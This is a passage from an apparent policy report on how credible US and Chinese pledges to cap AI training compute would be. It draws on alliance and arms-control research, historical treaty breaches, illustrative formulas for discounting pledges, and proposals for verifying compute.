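Governments could also keep a register of who owns large groups of chips. MIRI's draft would cover any group with the computing power of 16 or more H100s. Two other proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* start at 10¹⁷ and 10¹⁸ operations per second, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s. Epoch put the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s in late 2025. If owners had split them all into groups of the minimum size, inspectors would have had about 16,000 sites to watch with a minimum of 1,000 H100s, 157,000 with a minimum of 100 and 980,000 with a minimum of 16. The smallest of these figures is three times the number of chemical plants open to inspection, though the true numbers would be much lower because most AI chips are in large data centres.

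A limit of 16 H100s would have caught Covenant's participants, since eight B200s have about the power of 18 H100s. It would have missed most of those in Pluralis-8B, who used consumer cards. A register that included gaming computers would be enormous and unpopular, and it would still not show what anyone was training.

Another approach would make each government responsible for the participants under its jurisdiction. An AI treaty could require each one to ban knowingly contributing to a training run above the cap, and the ban could also cover citizens abroad, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention. The law would have to count the whole run, not just each participant's share, as BIS does when it adds up data centres that work together. Otherwise twenty participants could each stay under the cap while their joint run exceeded it.

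Under this duty, each government would investigate its own residents and share what it found with the others, so none would need to see the entire run. Since the United States and China have most of the world's advanced chips, a network that lost participants in both countries would struggle to reach a high cap. But participants could be hard to identify, and some countries would not join or could not enforce the law. A government in such a treaty could truthfully promise to prosecute residents who took part in a forbidden run, but it could not promise that nobody would finish one.

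## Democratic openness and authoritarian command as grounds for trust

Even when a government promises only what it can deliver, its rivals have to decide how far to believe it. The two governments whose promises matter most are a democracy and a one-party state. One argument is that the democracy is easier to trust because its press, courts and opposition make cheating hard to hide. The other is that the one-party state is easier to trust because its companies obey once it has made a decision. Political scientists have tested parts of the first argument, mostly on military alliances and threats of war.

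### The case for each system

Charles Lipson's *Reliable Partners* (2003) argues that democracies' promises are easier to trust. Foreigners can follow a democracy's debates, so they know what it has promised and how much support the promise has. Its constitution outlasts its leaders, and its courts and legislature make sudden changes of policy harder. A leader who breaks a promise has to face voters and a press that can publish the evidence. Lipson used the argument to explain why democracies rarely fight each other, so it works best when both sides are democracies. Applied to AI, it would give China more reason to trust the United States than the United States has to trust China.

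Political scientists call the penalty that leaders face at home for breaking their word an audience cost. James Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), modelled a crisis as a contest in which two leaders repeatedly choose whether to attack, back down or escalate. The penalty for backing down grows the longer the public confrontation lasts. A leader who is bluffing therefore has a reason to give up early, and one who keeps going shows that he probably means it. Kenneth Schultz added that opposition parties have the motive and the information to expose a bluff, so their support makes a government more believable. If Democratic leaders in Congress endorsed a training cap that President Trump had signed, China would learn that the cap might survive the next election.

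The case for trusting a command state's pledges starts from the weaknesses of American ones. Xi Jinping does not need votes from a hostile legislature, and a Chinese judge is unlikely to suspend his order because a statute is unclear. He has been in power since 2012, long enough to carry out what he signs. Chinese technology companies submitted quickly to regulators in 2020 and 2021, which suggests that he could make them accept a cap.

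A promise about fentanyl, a synthetic opioid, is a closer test, because Xi made it to an American president and it concerned private companies. In December 2018 he told Trump that China would control all varieties of the drug, so that chemists could no longer evade the law by slightly altering the molecule. The rule took effect five months later, and direct shipments of finished fentanyl from China to the United States fell sharply. But Chinese suppliers began selling the ingredients to Mexican cartels. Beijing suspended its cooperation on drugs in August 2022 to protest House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan, and resumed it in late 2023. China had quickly done what it promised, but Americans still argue over whether it was unable or unwilling to stop the sale of ingredients.

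### Whether leaders pay for broken promises

In 2008 Jessica Weeks challenged the idea that only democracies have audience costs. She argued that an autocrat can also fear punishment if senior colleagues can remove him and dislike leaders who back down, and if foreigners can see that he is vulnerable. Soviet leaders removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964, and nearly all of them kept their jobs. An autocrat who personally controls the secret police and appointments has much less to fear from his colleagues.

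Weeks tested this on military disputes between 1946 and 1999. She counted how often the target of a threat or use of force responded with military action of its own, on the theory that targets resist less when they believe the threat. After accounting for factors such as military power and distance, she estimated these probabilities:

| Government making the threat | Chance that the target resists |
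|---|---|
| Stable democracy | About 27% |
| Single-party state | About 27% |
| Military regime | About 37% |
| New democracy | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | 48% |

The estimates have wide margins of error, but single-party states did about as well as democracies. Weeks's data classed China as a single-party state. That label may fit China less well now, because Xi had the limit on presidential terms abolished in 2018. In October 2025 the party expelled nine senior officers, including a vice-chairman of the commission that runs the armed forces. Weeks took repeated purges as a sign that a leader has little to fear from his colleagues.

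Alexander Downes and Todd Sechser objected in 2012 that many disputes in this kind of data contain no real attempt to coerce anyone. When they looked only at explicit demands backed by threats, democracies had no clear advantage. Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard had questioned in 2011 whether audience costs matter at all. They found hardly any leaders in crises since 1945 who were constrained by fear of looking inconsistent. Leaders usually avoided threats that would commit them completely, and voters cared more about the policy itself than about whether the leader had kept his word. Authoritarian opponents did not seem to think about democratic threats the way the theory requires.

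These studies concern threats, while an AI pledge is a promise of restraint. Stephen Chaudoin's 2014 survey experiment on trade agreements is closer to the AI case. Americans with firm views on trade reacted little when told that a policy would break an agreement, while those without firm views minded more. American voters who see AI as a race with China might likewise forgive, or even reward, a president who abandoned a cap. In China, senior officials might punish Xi for a breach that embarrassed the country, but they could as easily approve of a secret breach that gave it an advantage.

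### What broken alliances show

Alliances offer better evidence on promises, because researchers can compare what a treaty required with what the allies did. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, studied commitments between 1816 and 1944 and found that states kept about 75% of them when war came. An earlier count put the figure at only 27%, largely because it classed allies as unreliable for not fighting even when their treaties did not require them to. States were more likely to break commitments after their power or their way of making policy had changed. Non-democracies broke more commitments than democracies, but major powers also broke more than minor ones, which counts against both the United States and China.

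The effect of a new leader is especially relevant to AI because American presidents change often. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied alliances between pairs of states from 1919 to 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance early when a new leader came to power with the support of different groups in society from their predecessor, but democracies were not. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, attribute the difference to how democracies choose leaders and make policy, which gives a new leader less room and less reason to change course. If they are right, the stability of a Chinese pledge may depend more on Xi, who is 73, than on the Chinese system.

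Other researchers doubt that democracy itself makes states more reliable. Nieman and Gibler argue that countries in peaceful surroundings are more likely to become democratic, and that democracies are no more reliable than other states facing similar levels of danger. Erik Gartzke and Kristian Gleditsch found in 2004 that democracies were less likely to come to an ally's aid, perhaps because their policies shift as majorities change.

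Democracies may also keep their promises because they promise less. In *Careful Commitments*, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds found that alliance treaties signed between 1815 and 2003 were more likely to require consultation in a crisis, rather than commit the parties in advance to fight, when the parties were democracies. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom similarly argued that states often comply with treaties that require little of them. The White House accord with AI companies fits this pattern.

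A change of leader also explains less than one might expect. *Paths towards coalition defection*, a study of democracies that sent troops to Iraq, found that new leaders brought them home early only when they were on the left and had no election coming up. Leaders who had sent the troops ordered many of the withdrawals themselves.

### From alliances to arms limits

Findings about alliances carry over only partly to a cap on AI training. Everybody notices when an ally's army fails to arrive, so its leader may face consequences at home and abroad. A government that secretly breaks a training cap faces none until somebody finds out. The alliance studies also barely cover involuntary defection, because governments command their own armies, whereas a democracy that is an excellent ally could still know little about what its laboratories are doing.

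The 2009 study applies best here, since leaving an alliance early resembles leaving an arms agreement after a change of government. But an alliance joins states that fear a common enemy, whereas each side in an AI agreement would limit its own strength for a rival's benefit. A new leader could therefore more easily present withdrawal as patriotic.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union helped negotiate the Biological Weapons Convention, signed it in 1972 and was a party when it took effect in 1975. By then it had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and drugs. Some of its institutes did real medical work, which made this cover more convincing, but its main purpose was to develop weapons from diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, put its staff at more than 30,000. Many of them knew only their own part of the work.

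The Soviet government had enough power over its institutes to make them comply with any pledge, but it used that power to hide the programme. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a separate military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, an explanation no Soviet newspaper or court was free to contradict, and the KGB took away hospital records. American officials suspected a weapons accident, but some respected Western scientists thought the story about meat was plausible.

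The West learned the scale of the programme in October 1989, more than 14 years after the convention took effect, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain. Soviet officials still obstructed American and British visitors who toured four sites in January 1991. Boris Yeltsin admitted the violations in 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

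This was voluntary defection from the beginning. A comparable AI programme could look like an ordinary company, with private shareholders, a popular chatbot and one computing cluster used by the army. The more control a government has over the company and its staff, the longer it could keep that cluster secret.

### An agreement that ended after an election

In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. President Obama treated the agreement as a political commitment and did not ask the Senate to approve it as a treaty. Majorities in both houses of Congress opposed it, but Senate Democrats blocked a resolution that could have stopped it.

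Trump campaigned against the nuclear agreement with Iran and announced the American withdrawal on 8 May 2018. UN inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's nuclear limits. American law allowed him to bring the sanctions back, because Obama had lifted many of them through waivers that a president had to keep renewing. Some international lawyers argue that the withdrawal conflicted with a Security Council resolution endorsing the deal. About a year after the withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the limits.

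Audience costs did nothing to protect the agreement, because Obama had made the promise and Trump's supporters wanted Trump to break it. However, openness did give Iran a warning. In March 2015, before the negotiations ended, 47 Republican senators wrote publicly to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such a deal "with the stroke of a pen". Iran could have foreseen the reversal, while the United States had no similar warning about Biopreparat.

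A treaty might not have lasted longer. Since 2002, the United States has left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Open Skies Treaty, all of which the Senate had approved. In each case the president withdrew without asking Congress to vote. But a president cannot repeal a statute without Congress, so a domestic law capping training would be harder to undo than the international agreement behind it.

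The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American research group sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington errs the other way and is so anxious to protect agreements that it keeps observing them long after its opponents have stopped. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this, since the United States publicly accused Russia of a violation in 2014 but did not leave until 2019. The United States may therefore keep a pledge for years while a partner cheats, yet a new president may still abandon it within months of taking office.

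### What openness reveals about training

China can read almost everything American politicians say about AI, but it cannot learn from their statements what is running in a data centre in Texas. Listed companies such as Google's parent, Alphabet, report their spending on buildings and equipment every three months, but they do not have to report training runs. A run of 10²⁶ operations costs about $140 million in rented chips. For a company that spends $100 billion a year, that is 0.14% of the budget, and nobody could find it in the accounts.

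Companies outside democracies also publish spending figures. MiniMax and Zhipu publish accounts because they sell shares in Hong Kong, and Alibaba also has shares in New York. Chinese developers have sometimes disclosed more about training than American ones. DeepSeek's December 2024 report on its V3 model gave the number of active parameters and training tokens, which imply about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and the computing used to train it from its 2023 report, citing competition and safety. But DeepSeek chose what to publish, and outsiders could not check it. A company that was breaking a cap would presumably publish nothing or understate the figure.

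### Employees who talk

Employees can reveal what the accounts leave out. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messages in early 2023 and taken details of its technology. OpenAI had told its staff but not the public or the FBI, and the newspaper learned of the breach from people who knew about it. The September 2026 report that OpenAI's executives had dismissed safety warnings also relied on insiders.

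Companies can use financial penalties to discourage employees from speaking out. In May 2024 the news site Vox revealed that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then released former employees from the agreements.

California's frontier AI law protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents when they report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. They must reasonably believe that the developer is breaking that law or creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. An engineer who knew only that a training run had exceeded an international cap might have no protection. In the European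 Union, the general whistleblower law has explicitly covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and in some circumstances it protects people who go to the press. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect AI workers across the United States.

None of these laws protects an employee who informs a foreign government. An American engineer who sent training records to Beijing could go to prison for economic espionage, and a Chinese engineer who sent them to Washington would risk a harsher punishment under a counter-espionage law that China broadened in 2023. A rival therefore gains from American whistleblowers only if their information becomes public or the US government passes it on. Officials must also take the tip seriously, which Japanese officials did not do with Kumagai's letter about Toshiba Machine.

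Leaks may come too late as well. Suppose 200 people know about a forbidden run and each has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one talks is 87% within a year, but only 42% within the 100 days of the run. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the figures fall to 18% and 5%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a closed state can keep a short project secret and even an open one might.

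The physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War, proposed that disarmament treaties give citizens a legal right and duty to report violations to an international body. An AI agreement could give laboratory staff the same right and duty. China would find this harder to accept than the United States would, because it would have to let its citizens give secrets to foreigners. American negotiators could learn something from China's response about how much it expected to hide.

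### How much inspection a state can bear

Inspections could replace much of this guesswork. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that with good enough monitoring a state does not need to trust its rival, because it would detect cheating in time to respond. But inspectors also see things that would help their own state in a war or an arms race.

Their model has one state that might arm in secret and another that watches it. The first state keeps a deal if the expected loss from being caught is at least as large as the expected gain from cheating. Leaving out a small adjustment for time, the condition is:

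[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side detects an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is the reward for compliance that the cheater would lose, G is what it would gain from success, and k is the cost of the effort. With S = 30, G = 100 and k = 2, τ must be at least 50% if λ is 20%, and at least about 90% if λ is 30%. A state that could train a dangerous model quickly would therefore have to accept much closer monitoring.

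A state may refuse inspections even if it is complying, because of what else the inspectors would learn. Iraq obstructed UN inspectors in the 1990s although it had given up its weapons programmes by 1996. The sites they wanted to see included Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office that guarded him, and the United States was trying to overthrow him. According to Coe and Vaynman, American officials took his resistance as proof that he had weapons.

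Inspections should expose fewer secrets in an open society. Coe and Vaynman contrast a state with a free press and sites that belong to civilian firms with one that controls its press and keeps the relevant sites under military control. American AI laboratories seem to fit the first description, and most Chinese ones seem to fit it too, except that China's press is not free. But democracies have also refused inspections. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of its forces because they would have shown how weak it was, and the great powers limited only large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards.

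A large data centre, like a warship, is hard to hide, since satellites can find it and suppliers' records can help to count its chips. The work inside is harder to check because it can switch from civilian to military uses, as aircraft factories of the 1930s could switch from airliners to bombers. Inspecting that work is also riskier than inspecting a missile factory, because an inspector who copied a model's parameters would have the model itself, not just knowledge of how to build one.

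The INF Treaty shows one way to verify compliance while exposing fewer secrets. American negotiators first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that they did not want Soviet inspectors in their own most sensitive factories. The two sides settled on narrower access and used a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving a factory was of a banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Researchers have proposed tools for AI that would similarly limit what is revealed, by reporting only the size of a training run. Coe and Vaynman also suggest a third party that sees everything and reports only whether each side is complying, although both sides would have to trust it.

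### How the two systems tend to fail

If an open state with private laboratories breaks an AI pledge, the cause is more likely to be a company evading supervision or a new government publicly abandoning the pledge, whereas a command state such as China is more likely to break one through a decision it conceals. China could also break a pledge involuntarily, but outsiders would have trouble telling this from a breach its government had secretly ordered.

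The evidence for this pattern is moderate at best. Nobody can count the breaches that stayed secret, so no data set can show how often either kind of state cheats. Arms agreements are few, and the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia account for many of the best-documented failures. Biopreparat and the Iran agreement are also extreme examples. The alliance studies support the weaker claim that democracies have on average kept their commitments somewhat better, and even that is disputed.

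Germany in the 1920s is a clear exception. It was a democracy with a free press, yet it broke the Treaty of Versailles by secretly training pilots and testing aircraft at a flying school in Lipetsk, in the Soviet Union. The Manchester Guardian exposed its army's dealings with the Soviets in December 1926. The Social Democrat Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in parliament later that month, and the government fell, but the school stayed open until 1933. In 1931 a German court sentenced the editor Carl von Ossietzky to 18 months in prison for publishing an article about secret military aviation.

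Germany's neighbours did at least learn from publicity that something was wrong, within about two years of the school's opening. West Germany kept up its denials about Rabta for about six weeks, then published the warnings it had received. A rival can expect to learn of an open state's breach sooner, but it may still have to decide how to respond if the state does not intend to end the breach.

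## How far a rival should discount a pledge

Breaches by companies often stay hidden for years, and the responsible government is seldom the first to find them. The table compares cases by what a government needs to vouch for a firm: legal power over it, the ability to see what it does, and the ability to stop it in time. The last column shows how long it took from the start of the conduct until another government had a specific account of it.

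| Case | Power | Sight | Ability to stop | Who revealed it | Time until another government knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toshiba Machine, Japan | Export licences, on weak legal ground | Officials read forms but did not inspect goods | Could have refused the licence | A former trading-company manager | 3 years |
| Imhausen, West Germany | Over equipment but not plans | Scattered warnings | Little without a new law | Informants and foreign intelligence | At most 3½ years |
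| Late US chemical declarations | None over companies until 1998 | Little | Congress could have acted sooner | Nobody needed to | None |
| TSMC chips in a Huawei processor | US export rules that reach Taiwan | Depended on TSMC and its customer | Good once TSMC knew | A research firm that took the processor apart | Unknown |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | Little over training | None at the time | None at the time | OpenAI | 12 weeks |
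| Alleged copying by Chinese developers | Strong | Disputed | Probably good | American developers and agencies | Under 2 years |
| Open-weight releases | Before release only | Complete after release | None after release | The developer, by publishing | None |
| Biopreparat, Soviet Union | Complete | Complete | Complete | A defector | More than 14 years |

No pledge covered the Medicare break-in, the alleged copying or the open-weight releases, so these cases show what governments could see and stop, but they don't show whether governments keep their pledges. The table also overstates how often supervision fails, because successful supervision rarely becomes known.

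Routine government checks were not the first to expose the problem in any of these cases. Most of the information came from people or companies with first-hand knowledge. Japan and West Germany both received accurate warnings and closed their inquiries, so more tips alone would not have been enough.

The cases differ most in the government's intentions. The Soviet Union had the most control over its institutes and kept its breach secret the longest, so a rival has to judge intention and control separately.

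### Putting numbers on the discount

A simple formula combines the two judgements:

R = s × Π(1 − p(1 − d))

R is the chance that the pledge holds for a year, and s is the chance that the government intends to comply. For each firm, p is the chance that it tries to break the limit that year, and d is the chance that the government stops it in time. The symbol Π means that the bracketed terms for all the firms are multiplied together. A rival that starts from full trust should discount the pledge by 1 − R.

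Suppose a country has eight frontier developers, and its rival is 95% sure of the government's good faith. Each firm has a 5% chance of attempting a breach and officials stop half the attempts, so each firm has a 2.5% chance of succeeding. The chance that none of the eight succeeds is 0.975⁸, or 82%. Multiplying that by the 95% chance of good faith gives a 78% chance that the country keeps its pledge. The table compares this country with one whose government has tighter control but a worse reputation, using invented inputs for both.

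| Country | s | p | d | R over one year | R over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, loose control | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Trusted, better supervision | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Distrusted, tight control | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| Distrusted, better supervision | 0.75 | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Over one year, the trusted country with loose control and the distrusted country with tight control are almost equally reliable, but their pledges need different remedies. Better supervision removes more than half of the discount on the first country's pledge and almost none of the discount on the second's. If American negotiators feared that Beijing itself would order a breach, a Chinese promise to hire more inspectors would hardly reassure them.

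Loose control reduces a pledge's credibility much more over five years, because the companies have a new opportunity to break the limit every year. The formula also overstates credibility by treating the government's intention as settled at the start. The people who make decisions can change, and so can their aims as great power comes within reach, which *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) calls the "type shift" problem. A one-in-five chance that a new president would abandon the pledge within five years would lower the 0.78 for the trusted country with better supervision to 0.62.

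The number of developers matters as much as their honesty. Suppose a low threshold covers 200 unmonitored developers, each with a 0.5% chance of breaking the limit in a year. The chance that all of them comply is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%, even if the government is certain to act in good faith. A government may be able to vouch for eight laboratories but not for the volunteers and small firms that train models together over the internet.

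A rival would have to guess s from intelligence and past conduct, because there is only moderate evidence that one type of regime keeps its promises better than another. It could measure d more directly through drills in which a laboratory imitates a forbidden run without warning its regulator, while foreign observers time the regulator's response. If the regulator stopped eight of ten such runs in time, the best estimate of d would be 0.8, but with so few drills the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.44 to 0.97.

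### Breaches that coincide and breaches that matter more

The formula assumes that companies break the rules independently. But they watch their competitors, and one company's unexplained leap in capability could tempt others to exceed the limit too. Several companies might also use the same faulty monitoring software.

Suppose one year in ten is a "race year" in which each firm has a 16% chance of a successful breach, compared with 1% in other years. Each firm's average annual chance is still 2.5%. The chance of a year without any breach rises from 82% to 86%, because the breaches are concentrated in fewer years. But the chance of three or more breaches in the same year rises from less than 0.1% to about 1.2%. A rival might tolerate one company's breach but treat three in the same year as the end of the agreement, so it should care about this increase even though R has improved.

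R also counts every breach equally, although a leading laboratory that exceeds a cap tenfold could change the balance of power, while a start-up that slightly exceeds it does the rival little harm. Suppose a breach by the leading firm would do 100 units of harm and a breach by any of the other seven would do five. With the first country's inputs, the expected harm from companies is about 3.4 units a year. Raising d to 0.9 for the leading firm alone reduces the harm to 1.4, whereas raising it for the other seven reduces the harm only to 2.7. Yet R would improve more if inspectors concentrated on the seven. A government that wanted to advertise a low number of violations could therefore send its inspectors to those seven firms, even though inspecting the leading firm would prevent more harm.

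A breach ordered by the government may be the worst kind, because its armed forces could use the resulting model immediately. A rival might reasonably worry more about a 5% chance of a secret military programme than a 10% chance of a breach by a company.

### What a discovered breach says about intentions

When a rival discovers a forbidden training run, it has to revise its opinion of the government. Suppose it previously saw a 20% chance of bad faith, and thinks a government in bad faith would commit a breach half the time. By Bayes' rule, the new chance of bad faith is:

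(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × h)

Here h is the chance that an honest government would suffer such a breach. If the government's control is weak and h is 20%, a breach raises the chance of bad faith to 38%. If its control is tight and h is 2%, a breach raises that chance to 86%. These numbers are again invented, but whatever the numbers, tighter control makes a pledge more reliable and makes a breach stronger evidence of bad faith.

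How far a rival discounts a pledge depends on how much control it thinks the government has. Patell and Guest cite research on AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The research found that Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If Chinese officials assumed that Washington controlled its laboratories tightly, they would arrive at 86% when the true figure was 38%. American officials could try to correct them by explaining how little control they have. But a government acting in bad faith would give the same explanation, and it would be odd to claim little control while asking for trust.

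A government would be more persuasive if it reported the breach before its rival found out. Suppose an honest government promptly reports 80% of its companies' breaches and a government acting in bad faith reports 10%, perhaps because it expects those to come out, and that the rival eventually learns of the unreported breaches. The table shows the chance that the government is acting in bad faith under these assumptions.

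| What the rival learns | Weak control | Tight control |
|---|---|---|
| There was a breach | 38% | 86% |
| The government reported the breach promptly | 7% | 44% |
| The government did not report it | 74% | 97% |

If a government has weak control over its AI companies, promptly reporting a breach makes it look more honest than it did before the breach, when the rival saw a 20% chance that it was acting in bad faith. This benefit would shrink if governments acting in bad faith learned to report minor violations to gain trust, so the rival should give more weight to a report if it was unlikely to find the breach itself and the admission harmed the government.

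The rival learns much less from a year in which it discovers no breach. If it detects only one breach in five, such a year lowers its estimate of the chance of bad faith from 20% to about 18%.

### Responses that allow for honest failure

An agreement designed to end at the first breach would probably not last long. Suppose two countries were both like the trusted one with loose control, each with an 18% chance each year that a company breaks the limit. If every breach came to light, the agreement would have a 56% chance of collapsing within two years, even if neither government ever cheated.

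*Optimal Imperfection?* (Downs and Rocke, 1995) examines how states design institutions when they are unsure about politics at home or other states' ability to keep their promises. One example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), whose penalties for breaking trade rules looked too weak to work. *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) later explained that politicians expected to sometimes face overwhelming pressure to protect an industry but could not predict when. They therefore chose penalties high enough to discourage frequent violations but low enough to allow an occasional one. In the model, punishment lasts for a limited period, after which cooperation resumes, but states cooperate less deeply than they would under harsher penalties.

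Putnam's involuntary defection also appears in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Rosendorff and Milner 2001), which proposes an escape clause that lets a government under unusual pressure break a rule temporarily if it accepts an agreed penalty. Governments will use the clause constantly if the penalty is too small, and will abandon the agreement under severe pressure if it is too large. A government that accepts the penalty keeps its reputation because it has shown that it intends to return to the rules.

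An AI agreement could not copy this directly. A government can remove a tariff after a year, but a company that has trained a forbidden model keeps what it learned even if it deletes the model. A government also should not be able to buy permission for a dangerous run. The idea fits better as a response to a run that has already happened. For example, the developer's government could give up part of its computing allowance for the next year, and the other side could resume its own obligations once inspectors confirmed the reduction.

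Downs argued that when observers may be wrong about whether a breach took place, it is more efficient to demand stronger evidence before punishing and then to punish more heavily. A single unusual electricity reading might then justify an inspection, while suspending the agreement would require chip records or testimony as well. Politicians find this approach hard to defend because opponents can accuse them of ignoring violations.

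If a rival excuses every breach that a government could not prevent, the government also has less reason to acquire the means to prevent one. Downs pointed out that a government's incapacity is partly its own choice, since leaders decide how much attention and money to give to supervision. Sending the government money and experts after each failure could further reduce its reason to improve. The rival could instead excuse a first failure on condition that the government corrects its cause by a fixed date. Japan would have failed such a condition when it first closed the Toshiba file, but would have met it after reopening the investigation, because it rewrote its export law within five months.

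### Laws, inspectors and prompt reports

A statute passed before the pledge is signed raises d, because officials can act against the first company that breaks the limit. It also makes s more durable, because a later president cannot repeal the statute alone. This second effect is weaker in a country whose leader can ignore or replace the law at will.

An American or Chinese regulator can catch a disobedient company, but it will not report a run that its own leaders ordered. Inspectors who answer to an international body and have direct access to firms might find both, and leaders who expect discovery have less reason to cheat. If such inspectors raised d to 0.9 for the distrusted country in the model and raised s from 0.75 to 0.9, its R would rise from 0.73 to 0.89. Domestic inspectors who achieved the same d without changing s would raise R only to 0.74.

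A government can report a breach promptly only if companies report to it first. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare break-in about four weeks after documenting it. A government that wanted to warn its treaty partner within days would have to legally require its own companies to report much faster. An agreement could encourage reporting by prescribing a much lighter response to breaches that a government discloses before anyone else finds them.

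### Signals that a cheat would not copy

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, examines how governments and companies can show their intentions in AI. The report, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends costly signals, which are promises or actions that the sender can't back down from without political, reputational or financial loss. It cautions that these signals can confuse some audiences, and that the openness they require can conflict with privacy and security. It also notes that a company's incentives may differ from its home government's, so a rival could mistake a commercial decision for a message from the state.

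Patell and Guest apply the theory to a demanding case, in which the United States tries to convince its rivals that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to destroy them. They divide costly signals by when the sender pays and whether its later conduct affects the price:

| Signal | When the sender pays | Possible use with a training cap |
|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public promise that voters and allies would remember |
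| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Closing a large computing cluster |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Paying for inspections every year |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it can recover the money by complying | A deposit that it loses after a breach |

In the case Patell and Guest consider, sunk and instalment costs do little to separate honest governments from dishonest ones. A government that plans to exploit a decisive lead has even more to gain from calming its rivals, so it will accept these costs as readily as an honest one. Tying hands is more promising, but only if a government would lose more than it gained by breaking its promise. Patell and Guest doubt that audience costs alone would be high enough, partly because a state might stop caring about its reputation abroad once it was powerful enough to ignore other countries.

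Their pessimism applies less strongly to a training cap, which both sides could adopt well before either had such a lead. Patell and Guest themselves say that realistic uncertainty helps, because a rival that doubts whether the lead is possible needs less reassurance. Some spending also has practical effects beyond its value as a signal. For example, money for inspectors raises d even if a cheat would have been willing to spend it too.

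A government could lose its deposit because a private company broke the pledge, even if the government itself had not cheated. Suppose cheating would be worth $50 billion to a government and its rival had a 50% chance of discovering it. The deposit would have to exceed $100 billion to deter a government that cared only about money. If an honest government faced an 18% yearly chance of a company breach, and its rival had the same 50% chance of discovering it, the government would expect to lose about $9 billion a year and might refuse to join. The parties could return most of the deposit when a government reported the breach itself, but they would still need to agree on who held the money and who judged the claim.

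### Certifying countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes that an international organisation certify countries instead of individual firms. The organisation would check whether a country's rules and regulators met an agreed minimum standard. National regulators would still deal with the companies, so laboratories would have fewer secrets to show to foreigners. The proposal draws on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money-laundering, which set standards that governments apply to their own companies.

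Members would enforce certification by banning imports of goods made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell them advanced chips. Trager and colleagues suggest that a country that fails to enforce these bans should lose its own certificate. Countries normally have to organise a joint effort to punish a violator, and each hopes the others will do it. Under this rule, members could leave a violator unpunished only if they agreed to do so together.

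The plan would be most useful where many small developers might move to a country with weak supervision. A country with few experts could ask the organisation to monitor its firms, which would raise d at low cost. But customs officers would struggle to enforce the import ban, because they can't tell from a shirt or a spreadsheet which model helped to produce it.

Certification would add less credibility to a pledge between the United States and China. The certifier would judge whether each government could supervise its companies, but a rival would have other reasons to discount the pledge. The proposal also excludes AI that a state builds for its armed forces or intelligence services. Few members would stop buying from either country for long if it lost its certificate, so the threat to withdraw one is most credible against the countries that matter least to the balance of power.

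### Checking firms without trusting their government

A rival could rely less on another government's word if it could check the computing directly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides this task into confirming that companies used their declared chips as they claimed and confirming that nobody is hiding other data centres or large scattered groups of chips.

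Baker and colleagues describe six largely separate sources of evidence: security features inside chips, devices that record the data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If the parties fully developed each source, a government that wanted to hide a run would have to defeat all six. The study considers whistleblower programmes relatively ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The study covers only operations that use thousands of chips for several months, not smaller distributed runs.

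In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues similarly judged that states could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but could after five years of serious effort. Their plan combines special devices in each data centre with a separate facility that both sides have examined and trust, where computers could analyse the evidence without revealing a company's secrets. They deliberately assumed difficult conditions, in which developers could spread training over many small sites and methods would improve quickly. Their timeline still depends on governments building and installing the equipment.

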